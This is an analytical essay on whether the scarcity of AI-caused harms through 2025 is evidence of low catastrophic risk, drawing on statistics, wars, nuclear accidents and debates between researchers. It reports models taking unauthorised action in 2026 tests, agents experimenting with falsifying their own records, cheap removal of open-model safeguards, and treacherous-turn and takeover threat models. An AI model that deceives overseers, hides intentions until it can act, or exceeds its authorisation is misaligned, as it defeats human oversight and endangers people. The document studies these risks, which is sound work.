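| Institutions and practical obstacles absorbed it | Harm rises slowly, which leaves time to respond | A lower estimate, if the obstacles would also stop an AI that was trying to get past them |
| The harm took place unseen | Known harm rises when people look harder | No reassurance, because the harm was not really missing |

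Several of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out a given kind of attack. With the AI available, 1% of them could learn how. One in ten of those would get past the safeguards, and one in ten of the people who got past would also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials. The expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If better models raise the 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, it rises to five a year.

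In this example, the safeguards and the obstacles each still stop nine attempts in ten after the models improve, yet harm rises. A lasting obstacle will therefore keep harm rare only if it stops nearly everyone or gets stronger as models do. The numbers are invented, and the real factors are not independent. People who want to kill strangers may be unusually bad at learning how, which would make the rise smaller, but better AI might also help them get around the obstacles, which would make it larger.

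### The case that the obstacles will last

The best argument for lasting obstacles is in *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Somebody has to turn a new AI method into a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories.

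Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption matters for safety because AI does harm mainly when people deploy it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but think people can limit its power. They argue that no sensible organisation would let an AI make important decisions before it had done well on less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

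They put little trust in a model's refusals as a defence against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user wants to sell something or steal a password. They prefer defences that act later in an attack, such as spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and checks on orders for biological materials. These work whether or not the attacker used AI, and AI can improve them. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software.

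This argument supports the third premise much better than the claim that AI is overhyped does, because it gives a reason for harm to stay low even if models improve quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat the missing harms as a guide to the future. In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that widely predicted risks such as election manipulation had not materialised, while chatbots' effects on some users' mental health had surprised most observers. They conclude that AI's social effects are hard to foresee, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as well as disaster.

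This view fits Rohit Krishnan's claim in Freethink that people make technology safe as they build it. He expects each advance to come from solving the problems people saw in the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Uber and Cruise had worse safety records, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit while Cruise was due to shut down. Regulators contributed by taking away Cruise's licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind.

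Building safely by trial and error works only if people can see a failure, work out its cause and survive it. When the cause is unclear, the problem may go unfixed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and that market pressure did little to make companies fix them. They also concede that a company could be so large that one failure would do enormous damage before the market punished it. Krishnan's argument is therefore convincing for ordinary product faults, but it gives little comfort about a catastrophe, which might leave nobody to learn from it.

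Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed their argument in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs but does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to change how it works. They rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to deal with attackers.

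Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the early internet, when malicious programs spread around the world and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws made systems harder to attack, without governments restricting computers. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this transition was painful, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They call governments' efforts at resilience so far underwhelming. That is hard to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the original argument, in which Narayanan said of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

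Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. On this view, slow change gives people time to prepare, but harm could rise if they don't use it.

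### The reply that weak models were a temporary reason

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks these obstacles will hold only while AI is fairly weak. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and will end up capable enough to get past most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The group also disputes that adoption is slow. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users, such as hospitals choosing a tool to predict sepsis, when the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

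These figures are good evidence that people adopt AI quickly when it is easy to use, but weaker evidence that they give it power. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still decides what to do. AI companies are more worrying because they are skilled users of their own models and few rules slow them down. By July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. If the danger begins inside one of these companies, slow adoption in hospitals and factories offers little protection.

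Both sides agree that monitoring and restricted access are useful now. The AI Futures Project thinks they can buy time while AI is near human level, but compares relying on them later to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Ordinary computer security works because most attackers have limited resources and no special interest in any one victim. Organisations that face foreign spies also need loyal staff, and the group argues that developers will similarly need AI systems that do not want to defeat the controls.

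That comparison assumes that AI will become as formidable as an intelligence agency, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people working with AI will remain a match for AI alone. The rarity of harms in 2023–2025 barely favors either view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because both sides would have expected the AI of those years to be fairly easy to control.

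The AI Futures Project also gives an example of people being misled by numbers that were low for a temporary reason. At the start of March 2020, some commentators doubted that Covid-19 would become a disaster, because disasters are rare and nobody had proved that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China. Others noticed that cases were growing exponentially. Case numbers outside China were low mainly because the virus had not had long to spread. The example is weak evidence about AI, since the group chose it to support its case, but it illustrates why the cause of a low count matters more than the count itself.

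Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be mostly right about the labour market of 2035, but challenges them on biosecurity, which it considers the most concrete catastrophic risk. The objection is strong against any argument that relies on slow adoption, because one attack could do enormous damage before most offices had changed how they work. It is weaker against their argument for resilience, which includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

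### The preparedness paradox

It is difficult to tell whether safeguards kept harm low, because successful prevention also removes the evidence that it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), collisions with pedestrians in the United Kingdom rose and then fell, and speed limits help explain the fall in deaths. Someone who saw only the recent figures might think that cars had never been very dangerous to pedestrians.

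The year-2000 computer problem is the most famous case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and other essential services would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth, but programmers replied that their repairs had prevented the failures.

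Where people prepared well, the absence of serious failures barely helps establish whether the danger was real. Suppose good preparation had a 90% chance of preventing serious failures if the danger was real, and that none would have occurred if it was not. The likelihood ratio of real danger to no danger is then 0.9. In a country that did nothing, the chance of escaping a real danger might have been only 10%. The ratio there would be 0.1, so the absence of serious failures would be strong evidence that the danger was never real.

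Some countries, including Italy and Russia, prepared much less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses hardly prepared at all, yet few of them suffered serious failures. This comparison is the best evidence that people exaggerated the danger of a general collapse. The economist John Quiggin and other critics concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited for something to break and then repaired it.

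However, countries that prepared less still benefited from the work of others. When a software company repaired a product for its American customers, its Italian customers could install the same repair. Countries that started late could learn from those that started early, and some depended less on old computers. If these advantages raised an unprepared country's chance of escaping a real danger from 10% to 60%, the likelihood ratio for its quiet result would be 0.6 instead of 0.1.

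Some faults also did real harm, even though the predicted collapse did not happen. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The critics are probably right that most such faults could have been fixed after they appeared. Waiting for faults to appear is sensible with a payroll system, but dangerous if the first failure might cause a pandemic.

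The year-2000 case suggests that we can test whether safeguards kept AI harm low by looking at what happened where there were no safeguards.

### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to a country that did not prepare, because people can often remove their safeguards cheaply. Researchers spent less than $200 to get one large open model to refuse only about 1% of harmful requests. Developers cannot see how people use their downloaded copies or recall them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of important releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Counting from that release, this natural experiment had run for nearly three years by the end of 2025.

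If safeguards were the only thing preventing AI disasters, people using models without safeguards should have caused some. They caused no visible disaster, which is good evidence that something else was also keeping harm low. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore goes too far in warning that the absence of visible disasters "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety."

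Safeguards on ordinary models are also too unreliable to have prevented the feared harms on their own. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what someone could find with a web search. Models fulfilled 17% of requests when testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when testers said they were researchers. Two models whose safeguards had been removed fulfilled 89% and 100% of requests.

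The testers asked each question only once and did not try to trick the models, so a persistent user would probably get more help. But they graded written answers, and the biology trial with novices showed that a good answer can still be far from success in a laboratory. The test is therefore much better evidence that safeguards fail than that those failures lead to deaths.

Disasters were rare even with open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed, which is evidence that safeguards are not the whole explanation. This experiment cannot show what else kept harm low, because weak models, a shortage of attackers and practical obstacles would each have made disasters rare. It also does not show that these causes will last, and the first will disappear as models improve.

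The experiment also covers only the abilities that open-weight models have already reached. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Among the major releases that Raschka highlights, the gap at launch ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon Ergo. The true gap may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

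Other measurements put open models further behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open AI, estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, with the best closed models able to complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking. The lag seems to be longest in hacking, which is also where AI most clearly became dangerous in 2026.

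Even a delay of a few months can matter, because people also need time to misuse a model. Only open-weight models released by the end of 2024 had been available for a full year by the end of 2025. With a delay of four months, the best of them would roughly match the best closed models of August 2024. The record of few harms through 2025 therefore includes a full year of unprotected access only to abilities of about that level. Stronger open models came out during 2025, but people had less time to misuse them.

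Even DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, may have been a weak test of how much harm capable open models can do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper contrasts R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks companies pay for. If the paper is right, capable open agents became available only after the years on which the argument from missing harms depends.

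The newest open models still had limits. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 is also far too large to run on a home computer. Its size is not a strong obstacle, though, because one person with enough computing power could remove the safeguards and let anyone use the model online.

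If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking ability, they will match the models involved in the July 2026 incidents around the start of 2027. Two years without serious attacks after that would be much better evidence of lasting obstacles than the whole 2023–2025 record.

### Attacks that few people heard about

Some of the feared harm had also happened with little public notice. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Attackers killed people long before chatbots existed, so many of these deaths might have happened anyway. The total is also far below the 10,000 deaths that would have counted as a warning shot in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But there were too many cases to say that violent people had no interest in AI.

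The number of known cases from 2023–2025 will probably rise, because a case may become public only when it reaches court, months or years after the crime. Terrorist groups may also be as slow as other organisations to adopt new tools. If so, this would partly explain why the harms were rare, but they might not stay rare, and people could still do harm with models released in those years.

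## What few small harms imply about very large ones

The argument's fourth premise is that small and large harms share causes. If they don't, low harms would not lower the risk of catastrophe, even if harms stayed low for reasons that will last. Statisticians face a similar problem when they use minor wars or accidents to estimate the risk of enormous ones. How useful the small events are depends mostly on whether the same process produces events of every size.

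### The rule of three

As far as anyone knows, no single event caused by AI killed 1,000 people in 2023–2025. If such events happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A common convention is to exclude any rate that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so the highest rate left is:

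r ≈ 3 / T

By the statistical rule of three, if no such event occurs in T years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T events a year. Three years without one therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only the claim that AI causes such events more than about once a year.

The rule also works for trials instead of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can exclude only a death rate above about 3%.

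It does not help much to count every chatbot conversation, rather than each of the three years, as a chance for AI to cause a disaster. If 3 trillion conversations had passed without a disaster, the upper limit would be one disaster per trillion conversations. With another trillion conversations next year, that limit would again allow one disaster a year, and more if use grows.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, but the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A doctor who expected the new dye to be about as safe, and was 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, should now estimate 0.022%. Statisticians sometimes start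 from a supposedly neutral assumption instead, but the paper shows that different choices of this assumption give limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

With no events to count, an estimate of how often they will happen depends heavily on what a person believed before. Someone might have expected one AI event with 1,000 deaths every three years, about as firmly as if they had watched for three years and seen one. After three more years with none, they should expect one every six years. Someone who began as if they had seen one event in a century of watching should barely change their estimate, to one every 103 years.

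### Extrapolating with a power law

To get from events with 1,000 deaths to a catastrophe, we need to know how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Under a power law, the frequency falls by the same factor each time the size goes up tenfold:

R(x) = R(1,000) × (x / 1,000)^(−a)

R(x) is the yearly rate of events that kill at least x people, and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If a is 0.5, events must be 100 times as large to be ten times as rare, so the tail is heavier.

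An event that killed a billion people, or about one in eight people alive, would be a million times as large as one that killed 1,000. The table shows how often such an event could happen if events with at least 1,000 deaths happen once a year, the highest rate the rule of three allows.

| Tail exponent | Most frequent rate of events with a billion deaths | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
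| 1.5 | one in a billion years | 0.0000025% |
| 1 | one in a million years | 0.0025% |
| 0.5 | one in 1,000 years | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | one in about 250 years | 9.5% |

Three quiet years would rule out all but a negligible risk of this kind of catastrophe if the exponent were 1, but they would be compatible with a risk of nearly 10% if it were 0.4. The true risk could be far below these limits, but the lack of harms alone would not show that.

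Nobody knows the exponent for AI. Estimating it requires many events of very different sizes. Existing records of AI incidents contain almost no large ones and rarely measure the damage. The table also assumes a constant hazard rate, although stronger models would presumably raise it.

If one power law covers events of every size and its exponent is known, an update about small events applies equally to large ones. Someone who halves their estimated rate of events with 1,000 deaths should also halve their estimate for events with a billion. But this holds only for dangers that follow the power law. If a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, with four percentage points from misuse that follows the power law and six from an AI takeover with a separate cause, halving the misuse risk lowers the total to 8%. The takeover risk stays at six points, because the rule of three can't be used to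 estimate a danger that does not produce small events.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common belief that once a disaster has a precedent, a far larger one must have at least a 1–5% chance. In the article's example, 20 coin tosses have less than a one-in-a-million chance of all landing heads, and 40 have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance. The table supports the objection, since with an exponent of 1 the chance of an enormous disaster would be tiny even if smaller ones happened every year.

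Coin tosses are a good comparison for a disaster that needs many unrelated things to go wrong, but not for a pandemic or a self-spreading computer program, where each infection makes further infections more likely. The article also argues that probabilities in large, complex systems tend to be close to either 0 or 1. If so, a middling estimate of the risk of catastrophe is probably wrong, but it could be too high or too low.

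### Wars

Wars are a well-studied case in which medium-sized events are a reasonable guide to very large ones. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, and the largest, the Second World War, had 16.6 million. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths fit a single power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53. (Clauset's published figure is 1.53, because he describes the probability of each exact size, not of each size or larger.)

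Clauset uses this pattern to estimate a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. If AI disasters followed a similar pattern, we could reasonably estimate the risk of the largest by counting the medium-sized ones.

However, Clauset's results show that a quiet period can be weak evidence of lower risk when losses are heavy-tailed. Large wars, which he defines as the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, occurred about every 6.2 years before 1940 and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. This "long peace", which many scholars take as a sign that the world has changed, could be luck. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62% of them included a period at least as long and as peaceful. He calculates that the long peace would have to last about another 100 years before researchers could confidently distinguish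 it from luck.

Clauset argues that the count of wars over 64 years is not enough to show whether the long peace was luck or a real change. He accepts that there is other evidence for a real change, including research on how trade and alliances prevent war. Three years of AI history is very short next to 64. The comparison is not exact, since three years could be informative about a harm that people had expected every month.

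Even for wars, the power law fits poorly below 7,061 deaths, and its exponent depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports that studies of whole wars imply a tail exponent of about 0.5–0.7, while the individual clashes within a war have one of about 1.5. Both can be right because a long war's death toll combines those of many clashes. In the table above, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 makes a catastrophe a million times rarer. An analyst who counted each AI-assisted hack separately could therefore get a much more reassuring answer from the same records than one who counted whole hacking campaigns.

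### Disasters with a separate cause

In some fields the largest events do not fit the pattern of the smaller ones. Didier Sornette, a researcher at ETH Zurich, calls these events dragon-kings. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he says they often occur near a tipping point and reveal mechanisms that the smaller events do not. Nassim Taleb's "black swans" are unpredictable events of enormous impact. According to *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets* (2012), a black swan, unlike a dragon-king, can be a very rare event that follows the same power law as the smaller ones.

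Nuclear accidents are one of the clearest examples. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946. For the 33 with a known release of radiation, the smaller releases fit a power law. The four largest, at Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, were far bigger than the power law predicted and similar to one another. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond some point one failure sets off others until nobody can control the accident. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. If they are right, anyone extrapolating from minor leaks would have badly underestimated the risk of an accident like Chernobyl.

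The financial damage from nuclear accidents shows another way small accidents can mislead. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, probably in part because of safety reforms after Three Mile Island. Yet the tail of the distribution became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues say that better control of complex systems often reduces small failures but makes extreme ones larger or more frequent. They also think operators began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without making anything safer.

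Something similar could happen with AI. Filters that stop everyday misuse would reduce the number of small harms, but they would do little about a model that breaks out of a laboratory test. A drop in small harms would then be evidence that the filters work, but almost no evidence about the larger danger.

*Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) also looked for dragon-kings in natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices, and concluded that some extreme events do depart from the power law. Sornette's 2009 list of systems with dragon-kings includes large falls in financial markets and even earthquakes, a standard example of a power law.

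The evidence for a separate class of disasters is always thin, because extreme events are rare. The nuclear result depends on four of the 15 releases large enough for the test, and it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012), a review favourable to the idea, still calls the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. These cases are good evidence that small events can be a poor guide to large ones, but they cannot show whether AI is more like war or nuclear power.

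### Models with a threshold

Infectious disease shows how a separate class of disasters can arise. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten in total before the outbreak dies out. At 0.99 others, it leads to about 100. Above one, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect. A hundred small outbreaks of a germ that spreads poorly are therefore weak evidence about the harm a slightly more contagious germ could do. This matters for AI-assisted biological attacks because most past attackers used agents that do not spread from person to person.

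Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the idea of a threshold to AI in general. A single number c stands for something like computing power, an AI's independence, or the strength of attempts to break its safeguards. It varies at random around some level. The loss Y depends on whether c has reached a critical value c*:

Y = 0 if c < c*

Y = g(x) if c ≥ c*

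Here x measures how far the AI system has moved from its safe state, and g converts that into damage. Below the critical value, the system returns to safety after any small disturbance. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, where the loss can be enormous.

On this model, an absence of harm means only that c has stayed below the threshold. For example, c might vary from year to year along a bell curve whose average is three standard deviations below the threshold in the first year and rises by one standard deviation each year. The chance of crossing the threshold would then be 0.1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 16% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Even with the risk rising this fast, there would be an 82% chance of no harm in the first three years.

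Perrier has no data on AI, and nobody has identified a single number that behaves like c. The mathematics also has a problem. Under Perrier's theorem, the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. This holds only if even the largest losses occur when c is barely above c*. But in the worked example, x grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so larger losses need c to go further past it. Very large losses are then common only if c itself sometimes overshoots by a very wide margin. The example therefore assumes much of the heavy tail it was supposed to explain.

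The model still helps show how a harmless record could end suddenly. AI agents are a mild real example. Once they could complete enough steps in a row, they went from no publicly known attacks of their own to several within months. But the damage was limited, so this supports the idea that harm can start suddenly more than the idea that losses can be enormous.

If there is a threshold, measuring AI systems' distance from it is much more informative than counting harms below it. Perrier recommends looking for such measures. *Black swans or dragon kings?* gives a modest precedent from electricity markets, where forecasters can partly predict price spikes if they know how much spare generating capacity is left.

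### Russell's chicken and Taleb's turkey

The best-known warning against trusting a record free of serious harm comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb retells the story with a turkey that people feed for 1,000 days. The turkey is most confident that they care about it just before Thanksgiving, when they kill it.

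By the rule of three, 1,000 safe days would put the turkey's risk of death at no more than about 0.3% a day. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes a constant risk, and the farmer had always planned to kill the turkey in time for the holiday. The stories therefore show that when a risk might be about to change, we can't infer that a danger is unlikely tomorrow just because it hasn't appeared so far.

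A farmer who wants a pet will feed the turkey for 1,000 days, and so will a farmer who is fattening it for Thanksgiving. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the feeding should not have changed the turkey's estimate of which kind of farmer it had. The turkey needed other evidence, such as what had happened to last year's turkeys.

A quiet record can still be evidence of safety, despite these stories. Imagine that a turkey starts with a 50% chance of being eaten by its farmer, and that 90% of farmers who eat their turkeys do so within 1,000 days. If the turkey is still alive after 1,000 days, its chance of being eaten has fallen to about 9%.

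The AI danger closest to the turkey's situation is Bostrom's treacherous turn, because an AI waiting for its chance to do harm and an AI that means no harm would both behave well in the meantime. Misuse is a weaker match because terrorists and criminals do not all coordinate their timing, so if the AI of 2025 had made mass murder easy, some of them would probably have tried it by now. People also have much better evidence than the turkey did, since they can test AI systems and sometimes read their reasoning.

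### Pasts that nobody could have observed

The record of past disasters may also be misleading because nobody can observe a history in which humanity died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of events that could end humanity. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the range of disasters we can't find in our past because we wouldn't exist if they had happened.

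Their simplest example concerns a huge volcanic eruption. P is the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it if it does. Among the histories in which people are still alive to look back, the share that contain an eruption is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

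The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would suggest, but points out that their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so the rate survivors observe is a fair guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

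The eruption example shows why. Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of 1/11. If the true chance of an eruption were 50% per period, humanity would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. If it were 1/11, the chance of surviving would have been about 15%. Survival with exactly two eruptions is about 5,000 times more likely if the true chance is 1/11 than if it is 50%. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues neglected the evidence from survival.

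Thomas adds a thought experiment in which Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Both know Earth's full history. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, because Jack would then never have existed. Thomas argues that they should still estimate the same risk, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on evidence they could have had. He compares this to tossing a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks when it lands heads. Once you know how many heads there were, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is fair.

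Thomas's argument seems right for the cases he discusses, though he acknowledges that it relies on a disputed view about how to reason from one's own existence. The earlier forum post *against anthropic shadow* also concludes that the ordinary method is probably sound, but allows that its author might have missed something.

Who is right hardly matters for the missing harms. If a deepfake had swung an election, or an AI-assisted attack had killed 10,000 people, almost everyone would have survived to hear about it. In the formula, Q would be 1 and the survivors' estimate would equal P. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth.

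The anthropic shadow could affect only the evidence we get from not having gone extinct, and three years of survival are weak evidence anyway. In the earlier example, three quiet years only lowered the probability that the hazard was 10% a year from 50% to 43%. If every catastrophe meant extinction and Ćirković and colleagues were right, that probability would stay at 50%.

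## Whether small disasters would come before a catastrophe

Whether smaller disasters would come before an AI catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen, so we can't tell from records of wars and nuclear accidents. A terrorist group with a pathogen, a faulty military system and an AI trying to take control would each produce different warning signs, and some might produce none.

Even if lesser disasters always came first, their absence would reassure us mainly about the near future. If a deadly illness always begins with a week of fever, someone without a fever can be confident they won't die of it tomorrow, but has learned little about their risk next year. The missing harms of 2023–2025 would support a low estimate of the risk for the next few years much more than a low estimate for the century. That support would also weaken once lesser harms began, as they did with AI agents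 in 2026.

### Why lesser disasters might come first

AI usually improves in steps, and companies release many models of uneven quality. If a model can carry out a terrible act, an earlier one could probably have made a poor attempt at it. People also make clumsy attempts, as the Aum Shinrikyo cult did with its nerve agent. We might therefore expect botched attempts at mass murder, and botched attempts by AI systems to escape control, before any succeed.

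An early failure becomes more likely as the number of AI systems grows. If 20 systems had bad goals, and each had an independent 10% chance of overestimating its strength and acting too soon, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. If their training were so similar that they all made the same decision, the chance would be 10%. In the British tests of July 2026, two models took unauthorised action but most never did, which suggests that models differ.

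Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a related argument about extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They write that when one species has wiped out another, it has been by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They think AI cannot do any of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. Even a superintelligent AI (one much better than people at almost any mental task) would need people until machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. Each major step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene, as would a government's decision to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

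These checkpoints differ from small disasters because machines could take over mining and chip-making without hurting anyone. The world could therefore pass several of them while AI did little harm. If the argument is right, it is reassuring that people still run the mines and factories, but that has little to do with how much damage AI did by 2025. The argument also covers only extinction, and an AI that needed human workers could still cause another kind of catastrophe by taking permanent control and keeping them working.

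Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that most of the checkpoints come too late. Once a superintelligence existed, it could probably get resources without anyone's permission, and it would expect people to try to switch it off. The only checkpoint they find promising is the decision whether to build such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker has summed up this solution as "don't build one." But it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and every developer then holds back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because new abilities often surprise developers and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

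Swoboda and colleagues' reply is convincing about a superintelligence that already has access to much of the world's infrastructure, but weaker about the systems that would come before it. An AI that is good at planning would still have to acquire resources such as a chip factory, and a system only slightly better than people might try and fail. The case for early disasters is strongest for these intermediate systems, and Swoboda and colleagues say little about them.

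### Why there might be no warning

A catastrophe could come without warning through what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad goals behaves well until it has a chance to achieve them. Such an AI would cause no small disasters beforehand, so its record would look like that of a safe system.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, December 2022), Holden Karnofsky explains why the two would be hard to tell apart. He wishes AI safety were more like car safety. Engineers can crash test cars and drive them on quiet roads, so they find most faults while little is at stake. With a capable AI, good test results might mean only that it is good at passing tests. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while many of his rivals were caught doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded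 that he had doped throughout his career.

An AI might also behave well only while people are in charge. Volkswagen similarly programmed some cars to turn on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Inspectors can test a car on a real road, but nobody can safely give an AI the chance to overpower humanity to find out what it would do.

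Karnofsky's other two worries are about how capable AI is. He thought the AI of 2022 was mostly too weak to deceive its supervisors, so studying it was like studying human medicine using only mice. He also worried that if AI becomes far more capable than people, methods that worked on earlier systems may fail in ways nobody can foresee.

The comparison with mice best fits the missing harms because most agents before 2026 were too weak to carry out a serious attack alone. Karnofsky expected this problem to be temporary, and it has eased. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying their own records, which gave researchers real deception to study.

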